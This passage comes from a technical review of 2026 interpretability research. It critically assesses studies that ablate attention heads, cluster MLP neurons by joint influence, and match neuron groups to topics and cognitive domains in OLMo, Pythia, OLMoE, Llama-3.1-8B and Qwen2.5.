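Most of those later heads are attention sinks, which attend mainly to the first token. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, found 207 sinks among the 224 heads in layers 2 to 15 of the trained OLMo, and none in layers 0 and 1. A random control would therefore contain about eight sinks. If removing a few sinks does little, this would explain why the controls had such small and similar effects. The largest z-scores in the study may then reflect a difference between early heads and sinks, in which case we could learn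 little from them about the clustering.

OLMo's synthetic test removed heads 0, 1, 2, 10 and 13 in layer 0, all of which attend mainly to the current token. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, removed the same five heads while OLMo continued sequences such as days of the week. Accuracy fell from 80.5% to zero. But in a layer-matched control, removing five other heads from layer 0 lowered accuracy by an average of 57.5 points over ten random draws, with a standard deviation of 18.1. The chosen group's drop was therefore only about 1.3 standard deviations larger than the control average. The comparison can't show the full difference, because accuracy can't fall below zero. Still, removing five random heads from this layer eliminates most of the skill on average.

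Xu found the five heads in that experiment without clustering, by ranking heads on how strongly they attend to the current token. Both methods picked the same heads, which suggests the group isn't arbitrary. The simpler method was therefore enough to find the cleanest group in the clustering study.

### What the damage means

The synthetic tests can't show that OLMo lost a working skill, because it could hardly do the task before the removal. It got 20 of the 2,000 texts right before the removal and 5 afterwards. Its initial loss was 9.47, slightly worse than the 9.20 from guessing evenly among the 9,900 tokens the answers came from. After the removal, the loss was 11.33, worse than guessing evenly among all the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. A loss that high means the model favoured wrong tokens, which can happen after any serious disruption.

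Removing the five heads raised the loss slightly more than removing all 16 heads in the layer (1.85 against 1.78). Xu takes this as a sign that the five account for essentially all of the layer's contribution to the task. The accuracies fit this less well, since the model got more texts right with all 16 heads removed (12) than with only the five removed. None of the five heads is among OLMo's known induction heads, which are in layers 2, 4 and 12. When Xu removed those three in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, the model got only one of the 2,000 texts right.

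On natural text, OLMo could do the task, and its accuracy fell from 27.8% to 10.4%. This is the best evidence in the study that a group found by clustering matters to a model. Pythia's result is harder to interpret, because the loss hardly changed while the target logit fell sharply. The two measures are related by

$$\text{loss}=\log\sum_v e^{z_v}-z_{\text{target}}$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. If the target logit fell by 3.00 and the loss rose by only 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95. The competing tokens' scores fell almost as much as the correct token's, and the average log-probability of the correct token barely changed.

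Xu suggests that Pythia has redundant pathways through which later layers partly make up for the missing heads. But the score of −52.5σ may mostly reflect a general shift in the logits. Subtracting 3 from every logit, for example, would lower the target logit by 3 without changing any probability. Xu recommends the target logit as the main measure for such tests, but it can fall either because all the logits shifted or because the model lost information about the right answer. The gap between the correct token's logit and a competitor's, which Xu used in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, would avoid this problem. Pythia's drop in accuracy, from 27.9% to 21.1%, is better evidence that its group of heads matters.

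Neither result shows that a group has a particular function, because Xu did not compare the damage on one task with the damage on others. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu made this comparison using a small model trained on children's stories and on a task that required retrieving a code word. Removing four heads from layer 0 cut retrieval accuracy from 84% to 15% but raised the loss on general text only from 1.71 to 1.82. Removing all 16 heads in the layer cut retrieval accuracy to 13% and raised the loss to 3.96. The four heads mattered mainly for retrieval, while the layer's other heads had a more general role.

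The clusters also depend on the texts. For the same model, clusters from synthetic and natural text had an adjusted Rand index between 0.00 and 0.15. A group that appears only with one kind of text isn't a fixed part of the model, but it may still help us study how the model handles that text.

### The mixture-of-experts counterexample

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has 64 smaller MLPs, called experts, instead of one MLP, and a router selects eight of them for each token. On the synthetic texts, OLMoE's clusters matched the labels about as well as those of Pythia and OLMo, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.193. On natural text, the index fell to 0.006.

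Xu suspected that different texts used different experts, and that the links between heads depended on the experts used, so they disappeared when all the texts were combined. To test this, Xu sorted the 2,000 texts into four clusters by how strongly the router favoured each expert in each layer, then fitted a separate Ising model to each cluster. The agreement returned to 0.191 in the largest cluster, which had 637 texts, but was at most 0.083 in the other three.

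Taking the best of four results raises the score even if the sorting is meaningless, so 0.191 shouldn't be compared with 0.006. To get a fairer baseline, Xu sorted the texts at random ten times. The best of the four groups in each random sort averaged 0.085, with a standard deviation of 0.035 and a maximum of 0.151. Sorting by experts scored 0.191, which is 3.05σ above that average.

This is reasonable evidence that routing matters, but the control was not exact. The random groups had about 500 texts each, compared with 637 in the successful cluster. With 255 other heads as predictors, a logistic regression can fit purely random states perfectly about 70% of the time for 500 texts but almost never for 637, and a perfect fit makes the coefficients very large and unreliable. Random groups with the same sizes as the routing clusters would give a fairer comparison.

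Xu chose a group of 22 heads, spread over eight layers, from the cluster of 637 texts. Removing the group lowered the loss on those texts by 0.65, from 4.20 to 3.55, while removing random groups lowered it by an average of 0.08. On the other 1,363 texts, removing the group lowered the loss by 1.25, compared with 0.20 for random groups. If the group performed a function specific to the 637 texts, removing it should have raised the loss on them and had little effect on the others.

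The results for accuracy and the target logit are less clear. On the 637 texts, accuracy fell by 1.7 points, about as much as when random groups were removed, and the target logit fell by 1.52. Xu says the logit moved in the wrong direction, but under the study's rules a fall counts as damage. On the other texts, accuracy rose by 1.2 points and the logit by 0.24. The group fails the test however these results are read, because passing requires the loss to rise.

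Xu concludes that these heads mostly add noise, and that they add more of it on texts with varied routing. Removing them may instead have improved the loss by making the model less confident. The intact model's loss on the other 1,363 texts was 7.65, a typical probability of about 1 in 2,100 for the correct token. A model that is too confident in wrong answers can improve its loss by spreading its probability more evenly, without learning anything about the right answer. Removing random heads also improved the loss on natural text in all three models, which fits this explanation. One could test it by dividing all the intact model's logits by a constant and checking whether the loss improves as much.

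The result shows that a statistically significant division into clusters does not always yield groups the model needs. It is weaker evidence about whether labelled groups have functions, because only two of the 22 heads had labels. The agreement of 0.191 must have come almost entirely from heads outside the group.

The result also does not rule out important groups of heads in mixture-of-experts models. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu chose five heads in OLMoE for attending to the right name in the indirect-object task. Removing them cut accuracy by 18 points, compared with an average of 0.5 for ten random groups from the same layers.

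Removing heads can also help a model without experts, so the effect isn't unique to OLMoE. In the same study, Pythia had to recall which of two people lived in which city. When Xu removed five heads that attended strongly to the right city, accuracy rose from 49% to 86%. Four of the five were mainly attention sinks. Xu did not run a removal test on OLMoE's synthetic clusters. Doing so would have allowed a closer comparison with Pythia and OLMo.

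### Attention patterns and function during training

Xu also removed heads to test whether they become important when their attention patterns form. Xu took the heads with a given label in the fully trained model and removed the same heads from earlier checkpoints. The table shows attention to the target as a multiple of attention to a random position, and a head needs a multiple of at least 30 to get a label.

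| Model and training so far | Heads' final label | Attention to target | Loss, z-score | Accuracy, z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 0.5 billion tokens | First token | 1.0 | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | Previous token | 74 | −5.4 | +1.4 |
| Pythia, 2 billion | First token | 3.1 | +2.6 | −1.9 |
| OLMo, 2 billion | First token | 0.6 | +0.4 | −6.1 |
| OLMoE, 419 billion | First token | 29.6 | −0.1 | −6.1 |
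| OLMoE, 838 billion | First token | 187 | −0.1 | −5.8 |

In OLMo, removing the heads that later became first-token heads hurt accuracy after 2 billion training tokens, when they did not yet favour the first token. In Pythia, the previous-token heads already had a strong pattern after 1 billion training tokens, but removing them improved the loss. In OLMoE, attention to the first token grew sixfold between the last two checkpoints, but the damage from removing the heads, relative to controls, changed little.

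The participation ratio, another possible sign of function, did no better. It measures how many directions a head's output uses across texts, and is 1 if the output always lies along a single direction. For Pythia's previous-token heads, it had reached 32 after 1 billion tokens of training, when removing those heads did no harm.

The results for first-token heads are hard to interpret because Xu doesn't report how many heads were removed. By the end of training, 207 of OLMo's 256 heads are first-token heads. Removing all of them would leave only 49 others, too few for a separate control group of the same size. The damage might come from losing something these heads do, or from removing a large part of the model.

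An early effect also doesn't mean that the heads already had their final roles. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu followed individual heads through training and found that some changed roles. One OLMoE head started as a strong induction head, then lost that pattern completely and came to attend to earlier copies of the current token. Removing it from the trained model still cut accuracy on the synthetic task by 3.1 points, 5.5σ more than removing random heads from the same layer. Another induction head became an attention sink, and removing it at the end of training had almost no effect.

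By contrast, the attention pattern of Pythia's previous-token heads may not have been useful yet, because the induction heads that rely on it had not formed. After about 1 billion tokens, the head that became Pythia's strongest induction head attended to its target only 3.9 times as much as to other positions, compared with 172 times after 6 billion. Removing the previous-token heads at the later checkpoint would show whether they become important once the induction heads have formed.

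## Neurons grouped by their joint influence on predictions

Xu clustered at most 256 attention heads per model and removed one group per test. In November 2026, Shilov and colleagues searched for groups among the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B and tested thousands of these groups on millions of prompts. Their network links neurons that tend to influence the same predictions, whether or not the neurons' activity is correlated.

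### From attributions to groups

The search used ten million prompts, each a text that breaks off at some token. Half came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from web pages about mathematics. Another half a million covered special cases such as computer code and quiz questions. At the last token of each prompt $x$, every neuron $j$ gets the score

$$a_j(x)=\left|\,h_j(x)\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y\mid x)}{\partial h_j(x)}\right|$$

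where $h_j$ is the neuron's value and $\hat y$ is the token the model considers most likely to come next. The score is a straight-line estimate of how much the log-probability of that token would change if the neuron were zero. A neuron with a value of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 scores 0.6. The formula drops the sign, so a neuron that works against the prediction can score as highly as one that supports it.

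As a check, Shilov and colleagues looked for neurons that other researchers had already found with a different method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) had identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of the same model that add numbers. Removing them cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons left it at 86%. The 40 neurons in that layer with the highest average attribution on addition prompts include 17 of the 28, while a random 40 would usually include none. Only 15 neurons mattered for questions about weekdays, and the top 40 for those questions include 14 of them.

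For each prompt, the method keeps only the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 in all. This leaves 11,175 pairs to count per prompt, instead of every pair in the model. The cutoff also makes sense because attribution methods disagree more about lower-ranked neurons. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), two versions of one method shared 42 of their top 50 neurons in Pythia-1B but only 356 of their top 1,024. However, the method keeps five neurons even from layers that hardly affect the prediction, where the ranking may be mostly noise.

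Next comes the correction for popularity. If neurons $i$ and $j$ make the list on $n_i$ and $n_j$ of $N$ prompts, and do so independently, they should share about $E=n_in_j/N$ prompts. A standard z-score for the observed count $c$ is

$$z=\frac{c-E}{\sqrt{E\,(1-n_i/N)(1-n_j/N)}}$$

Here are three invented pairs, with $N$ = 10 million:

| Pair | Prompts per neuron | Expected shared | Observed shared | z |
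|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two common neurons | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 101,000 | 3.5 |
| Two rare neurons | 1,000 | 0.1 | 20 | 63 |
| Two common neurons that both favour mathematics | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 133,333 | 117 |

Shilov and colleagues kept pairs with a z-score of at least 8 and at least five shared prompts. The first pair gets no link despite sharing 101,000 prompts, while the second gets a strong link from 20. The correction doesn't exclude the third pair, whose neurons are independent within each kind of text. Each neuron makes the list on 20% of the mathematics prompts and 6.7% of the others, and because a quarter of the corpus is mathematics, the pair still gets a z-score of 117. This is the common-input confound again, and only the later removal tests can detect it here.

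The Leiden algorithm then divided the network at six resolutions, and the researchers pooled the groups of up to 128 neurons. They removed 17 "always-on" neurons, which appear on the list for more than 20% of prompts. Pooling the six resolutions raised the share of test prompts that the groups accounted for to 10.3%, from 5.7% with the best single resolution. A wider sweep of 14 resolutions raised it only to 10.4%.

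### Three tests for a group

The tests compare the model's probabilities for the next token before and after an intervention, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $p$ is the intact model's distribution over tokens $v$, and $q$ is the altered model's. The divergence is 0 if the two are identical. At 0.7, tokens sampled from the intact model have lost about half of their probability on (geometric) average, and at 0.2 they have lost about a fifth.

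For a given prompt, a group must pass all three tests in the same set of layers:

- Community necessity: zeroing the group's neurons in those layers gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Layer necessity: zeroing all the MLP neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, also gives at least 0.7.
- Sufficiency: zeroing all the MLP neurons in those layers, except the group and the always-on ones, gives at most 0.2.

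Without the layer test, a group could look sufficient just because the layers don't matter for that prompt. All interventions apply only at the last token.

The researchers chose the layers for each group by trying every unbroken run in the list of layers containing its neurons. A group with neurons in six layers has 21 such runs, and it passes if any of them works. With thousands of groups, there are many chances to pass on each prompt, so the results should be compared with a baseline given the same number of chances.

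### The group for "an"

One of the groups seems to make the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel sound, as English requires. The group passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 0.75. Without the group, the top prediction is "crucial", with a probability of 0.33.

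The group had already passed on those prompts, so they can't show how often it matters after "an" in general. Shilov and colleagues therefore drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an" without checking whether the group passed on them, and intervened on six of the group's neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14.

| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL | Average change in probability of the top token |
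|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove everything except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Remove everything except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top token initially had an average probability of 0.57, so removing six neurons changes most of these predictions drastically. The exceptions are mostly set expressions such as "to give you an example", where the model can presumably rely on the rest of the phrase. Keeping only ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers preserves the predictions almost completely.

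Removing the six does more harm than removing nearly everything in their layers, possibly because other neurons there promote words like "crucial" and the six normally outweigh them. Removing six random neurons did almost nothing, but this is a weak control because most neurons have little influence on any given prediction.

### Redundant and critical members

To see how the six neurons work together, the researchers first removed all the other neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones. They then tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts on which the full group passes.

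| Members kept | Average KL |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron has the largest effect on its own, but the other five can replace it completely. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. Researchers who removed the neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of the six matters. This is a good reason to test neurons in groups, and to have a method for choosing which groups to test.

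The redundancy also shows why ranking neurons within a layer is useful. When other neurons can compensate for a neuron, its own effect on the prediction may be small, but that effect can still be among the five largest in its layer.

A group that copies words from earlier in the text behaves very differently. In a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", removing the group's seven neurons changes the model's prediction from "Delta" to "location". Removing just one of them, in layer 23, raises the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Attention heads must first bring the name to the last position. The researchers suggest the group may work alongside induction heads but didn't test this.

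The tests apply to the group as a whole, so some members may contribute nothing. For example, a group containing one critical neuron would pass the necessity test whatever its other members did. Reporting the smallest subset that still passes the tests would separate the members that contribute from the rest, at least for groups small enough to try every combination.

In other groups, each neuron may do a different part of a job. Feucht and colleagues found that their 28 addition neurons split into clusters that each track the sum in cycles of a particular length, such as 2, 5 or 10. Two of the neurons track only whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, the model shifts probability to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity. Shilov and colleagues also found an addition group, of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19, but they don't report how many of the eight are among the 28.

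### How much of the model's behaviour do the groups explain?

A prompt counts as explained if at least one group passes all three tests on it. On about 8.9 million new prompts, the coverage was:

| Largest group allowed | Layers that one group must explain | Prompts explained |
|---|---|---|
| 128 neurons | at least 1 | 10.3% |
| 128 neurons | at least 4 | 8.7% |
| 128 neurons | at least 12 | 3.3% |
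| 16 neurons | at least 1 | 6.7% |
| 16 neurons | at least 8 | 2.5% |

As a baseline, the researchers swapped neurons between groups within each layer. This kept each group's size and layers the same but changed which neurons were grouped together. In an experiment with one million prompts, the shuffled groups explained about 3% of test prompts, compared with about 10% for the real groups.

So roughly three-tenths of the coverage doesn't depend on which neurons are grouped together. This isn't surprising for explanations of a single layer, where a group may have only one neuron. If that neuron is enough by itself, it will pass whichever neurons it is grouped with. Coverage of four or more layers should be better evidence that neurons act jointly, because a single neuron can't account for several layers, but the paper gives no shuffled baseline for it.

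"Explained" also means only that a few neurons can stand in for the MLPs of certain layers at the last token. The attention heads, the MLPs in all other layers and everything at earlier tokens keep working normally, so a group that explains one layer of a prediction doesn't explain the other 31.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, set a harder test for one behaviour of the same model, the agreement of a verb with its subject. They kept a set of neurons $C$, fixed all the other MLP neurons in the model at their average values, and calculated

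$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the gap in score between the right and wrong verb forms, $M$ is the intact model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron fixed at its average. About 200 neurons gave a faithfulness close to 1. No layer escapes this test, but the task is much narrower, since the sentences follow four templates and only the choice between two verb forms counts. When the researchers used the MLP's outputs as units, as Liu and colleagues did in their first ICA study, they needed about 100 times as many.

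Ordinary predictions seem to involve many more neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations in a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, raised the loss by only 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), counted how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token when the same rise in loss was allowed. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. OLMo 7B and Granite 8B, which are close in size to Llama-3.1-8B, needed about 105,000 and 170,000 respectively. Choosing neurons by influence instead of activation strength would probably lower these numbers, but a group of 128 is still likely to be a small part of what a typical prediction uses.

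The groups often do quite simple things. Shilov and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sort 5,281 of them into classes. It assigned 42.3% of the groups to common phrases such as "each other" and another 19.5% to lowering the probability of particular words. For example, one pair of neurons in layer 29 lowers the probability of "fractions" in a sentence from 0.74 to 0.21. Grammar accounts for just 2.9% of the groups but 15.3% of the explained prompts, because its rules apply widely. The labels are only a rough guide, because the classifier was given only prompts on which a group had passed, and these can't show whether the group also did something else.

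### What the method misses

The other 90% of prompts may still have sparse mechanisms. On some of them, removing the tested layers may have too little effect for any group to pass the layer test. The search also excluded the last two layers because attributions there looked less sparse.

Looking only at the last token is a serious restriction, because the method can't group neurons that act at different positions. To complete "2+5=", for example, some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 where they occur, and others may add them at the equals sign. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *ADAG* that in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, the layer-0 neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token more than half the time. The groups found in early layers may therefore cover only a small part of what those layers contribute.

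Another weakness is ignoring the sign of a neuron's influence, because a group can then mix neurons that push a prediction in opposite directions. *ADAG* avoids this by clustering neurons only if they respond to similar input tokens and push the output the same way. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Removing the cluster for Dallas and Texas lowered this to 52.7%, while removing an inhibitory cluster raised it to 98.4%. But *ADAG* starts from prompts about one chosen task, so it doesn't look for groups across a general corpus.

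At each resolution, Leiden also puts every neuron in exactly one group, although neurons can have several uses. Pooling six resolutions allows some overlap. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If so, small groups will rarely be enough for recalling facts. Consistent with this, retrieval and computation together make up only 2.9% of the explained prompts.

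Shilov and colleagues report that the groups are sensitive to the data used to build the network. Coverage was almost the same on old and new prompts (10.2% and 10.3%), but this shows only that a fixed set of groups works on new text. A useful test would be to rebuild the network from a different ten million prompts and compare the two divisions using the adjusted Rand index.

### Does influence work better than activity?

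The experiment with one million prompts also compared eight ways of choosing the top five neurons in each layer, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. This comparison gives unusually direct evidence on whether researchers can find working groups of neurons from activity alone. Coverage is the share of 852,263 test prompts that the first 10,000 groups explain, with groups chosen in the order that adds the most coverage.

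| How neurons were scored | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the token that actually came next | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the gap between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the neuron's output weights | 2.74% |
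| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled groups from the first method | 2.91% |

All the scores that use a gradient did far better than those that don't, and the choice of gradient made little difference. Differences in scale between neurons don't seem to explain why activation did worse, since standardising each neuron's values lowered coverage slightly.

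The activation scores did no better than the shuffled groups. But the shuffled groups consist of neurons that the gradient method had already selected as influential, so the comparison shows only that active neurons in their own groups explain about as much as influential neurons in the wrong groups. Testing whether grouping by activity beats chance would require shuffling the activation groups themselves.

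The choice of test prompts may also affect the comparison. A group is tested only on prompts where at least one of its members is in the top five of its layer. For the shuffled groups, the researchers used the top-five lists from the main score. They say that they used each of the other scores to pick its own top five, but not which lists determined the test prompts. If each score's own lists were used, an activation group would never be tested on a prompt where its members were influential but only moderately active, and its measured coverage would be too low. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the selection would have to exclude nearly three-quarters of the prompts that the activation groups could explain. Still, testing every group on the same prompts would remove the doubt.

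The tests also favour gradients by design. They measure how much a removal changes the next-token probabilities, and activation times gradient estimates that same change for a single neuron. The removals are real interventions on new prompts, so the result isn't circular, but it shows only that influence is the better guide to groups that matter for the output. Groups based on activity might still reveal something about what the model represents.

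These numbers also don't measure how well correlation networks work. The activation scores link neurons that are often among the five most active of the 14,336 in their layers, whereas a Pearson correlation uses a neuron's whole range of values. Two neurons could correlate at 0.9 but never reach the top five, and this experiment would then give them no link.

Even so, the result agrees with what Lange and colleagues found in small networks, where units that responded alike often had different effects. A direct test of correlation would group the same neurons twice, once by Pearson correlation and once by joint influence, match the group sizes, and run the three tests on both groupings with the same prompts.

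## Do neuron groups match topics and cognitive tasks?

Most of the groups that Shilov and colleagues found do small jobs, such as completing a set phrase. Other researchers have looked for larger divisions that match human categories, such as mathematics, writing or reasoning about other minds. Their results range from a close match to no match.

### Sorting neurons and texts together

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped neurons and texts at the same time, without choosing topics beforehand. They recorded neuron activity in three Qwen2.5 models on a mixed collection of instructions and built a table $A$ with a row for each neuron and a column for each text. Each entry is the neuron's average absolute activation over the text, standardised to make neurons comparable. The published scores suggest that standardising was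 the last step, so an entry of 1 means the neuron is one standard deviation more active on that text than on average.

A module here is a set of neurons $U_k$ paired with a set of texts $S_k$. For $K$ modules, the method maximises

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\sum_k\sum_{i\in U_k,\,j\in S_k}A_{ij}}{\sum_k |U_k||S_k|}\;\times\;\frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

The first factor is the average activation of neurons on their own module's texts. The second is a balance score, the harmonic mean of the module sizes. A module's size is its number of neurons times its number of texts.

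The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering. It holds the texts fixed and moves each neuron in turn to the module where it raises the score most. Then it holds the neurons fixed and does the same for the texts. It repeats both steps until no neuron or text moves.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B and includes K-means, a standard clustering method, for comparison. The balance column shows each score as a share of the maximum, which requires equal modules. This calculation assumes 7,000 texts, which fits both the balance scores and the accuracies. The accuracy column shows how well a simple classifier predicts a text's category from the average activity of each module.

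| Modules | Activation, Yu | Activation, K-means | Balance, Yu | Balance, K-means | Accuracy, Yu | Accuracy, K-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.445 | 0.400 | 98% | 50% | 0.600 | 0.512 |
| 10 | 0.702 | 0.639 | 97% | 55% | 0.754 | 0.707 |
| 15 | 0.870 | 0.797 | 96% | 16% | 0.824 | 0.791 |
| 20 | 1.008 | 0.903 | 96% | 5% | 0.818 | 0.793 |

Different texts activate different neurons, and the activations reflect real structure. Yu and colleagues found that a neuron's highest value across the ten modules averaged 0.702. If the table contained independent noise, that average would be only about 0.06.

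But the method imposes much of the neat division. Every neuron and every text must belong to exactly one module, even a neuron that is active on both mathematics and code. Yu and colleagues describe this as a simplification that captures each neuron's main function. The balance score also strongly favours modules of equal size. If nine modules are the same size and the tenth is a tenth as large, the harmonic mean is only about half the size of the large ones, so that division would need almost twice the activation to score as well as an equal one. K-means does not favour equal sizes, and its modules are far less equal, although its activation is only about 10% lower. Nearly all of the new method's advantage on its own objective therefore comes from balance, and there is no obvious reason a model's functions should be equally large.

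The classifier is a more independent test, since the objective doesn't use the category labels. The new modules beat K-means by only 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points with 15 or 20 modules. Any reasonable grouping captures most of the information about topic. A useful baseline would be the same number of principal components, which summarise the table without dividing the neurons into groups.

To name the modules, Yu and colleagues had a language model summarise texts that strongly activated each one. With 10 modules in Qwen2.5-3B, one was named "Algorithmic Programming" and another "Writing". With 20, programming split into modules such as code analysis and system programming, and writing split into creative, formal and professional writing. They take this as evidence of a hierarchy of functions, but asking for more modules forces some of them to split, and a language model can usually find a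 narrower name for a narrower set of texts.

The modules show which neurons are more active on which topics. The main paper reports no ablation, so it doesn't show whether the model needs a module's neurons to handle that module's topic.

### The neurons behind 46 tasks

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* starts instead from 46 tasks in four domains that neuroscientists associate with separate brain networks: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. It studies six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

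Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". At the last token of the prompt, the researchers scored every MLP neuron by

$$\text{attribution}_i=(z_i^{\text{original}}-z_i^{\text{alternative}})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's value and $m$ is the gap between the scores of the two answers. A neuron ranks highly only if it responds to the difference between the problems and that response affects the answer. For each task, they took the top 0.1% of the model's neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model.

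Overlap, measured by intersection over union, averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. The difference appeared in all six models, and the pairs of tasks that overlapped most were largely the same across models.

In terms of shared neurons, these percentages mean that two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their top neurons, while tasks in different domains share about 6%. Even within a domain, most of the top neurons differ from task to task. Domains aren't completely separate either, since two random sets of this size would share only 0.1%.

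To test the neurons' effects, the researchers took the top neurons for one task and ran the model on another. They replaced those neurons' values with the values they would have on the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points when the tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points otherwise. The results by domain are more uneven:

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap inside domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost inside domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
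|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average of 25.9 weights every pair of tasks equally, and 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs are in formal reasoning. The other three domains together average 14.3. Formal reasoning also contains some very similar tasks, such as adding two numbers and adding three. For social reasoning, the difference in accuracy loss was not statistically significant (p = 0.074 for the effect of social neurons on other tasks, and 0.146 for the effect of other neurons on social tasks).

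The intervention is also harsher than removal, because it feeds the model evidence for the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers compared it with setting the neurons to their average values or to zero. These are the points of accuracy lost inside each domain:

| Domain | Values from the alternative problem | Average values | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
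| Physical | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Replacing the neurons' activations with averages or zeros lowered scores in other domains by at most 0.7 points, so the domains still differ. But the model can do most of these tasks without the neurons.

The separation between domains is strongest for the most influential neurons. Sets of the top 0.05% of neurons overlapped 5.4 times as much within domains as across them, but sets of the top 5% overlapped only 1.4 times as much. The researchers point out that some of this decline is inevitable, because larger sets drawn from the same neurons overlap more.

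### Is it the task or the wording?

The researchers also clustered the tasks by the neurons they shared and cut the result into four groups to match the number of domains. The algorithm was given no other information about the domains, and its groups matched them with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. Because the method clustered tasks rather than neurons, it shows that related tasks rely on more of the same neurons, but not that each domain has a core of neurons that all its tasks use.

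Tasks in the same domain also use similar words. Clustering the tasks by the meaning of their prompts, using a sentence-embedding model, gave an index of 0.39. Simpler measures of wording gave values between 0.04 and 0.36. Wording therefore accounts for part of the match, but shared neurons match the domains better than any text measure.

These controls compare only the prompts. Attribution also depends on the possible answers, so two tasks may share neurons because both require a number or an emotion word. This is unlikely to fully explain the overlap in arithmetic, since problems written in digits also shared neurons with problems written in words. The explanation is harder to rule out for physical reasoning, where seven of the nine tasks use the same template of two worked examples followed by a short label. Three social tasks also use two worked examples, so comparing them with the seven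 physical tasks would show how much of the overlap comes from the format.

GPT-2 Small was another control. It answered both versions of a problem correctly 77% of the time in language but at most 9% in the other domains, where guessing would give 25%. It often preferred the same answer for both versions. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but showed little division among the three kinds of reasoning. The researchers conclude that the division depends on the model's ability to do the tasks. This is plausible, but GPT-2 is also at least 190 times smaller than the other models, and attribution is less meaningful when a model barely responds to the difference between two problems.

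The comparison with the brain is looser than the title suggests. The researchers acknowledge that many of the tasks have not been tested on people in a brain scanner. They assigned those tasks to brain networks according to what each network generally does.

### Localisers from neuroscience

Neuroscientists find a person's language network with a localiser, a short experiment that compares brain activity in two conditions. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used the same materials on 18 language models in *The LLM Language Network*. They presented 240 sentences and 240 lists of invented words, and selected the residual coordinates whose values were most reliably higher for sentences than for lists. Each removal experiment used ten of the models.

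Removing the top 1% of language coordinates lowered the average score on three language benchmarks from 73.3 to 44.8 across the ten models, while removing a random 1% lowered it only to 70.9. In Gemma-2B, removing only 46 coordinates cut the score from 69.7 to 45.4. The top language coordinates also responded more to ordinary sentences than to scrambled words, arithmetic or computer code.

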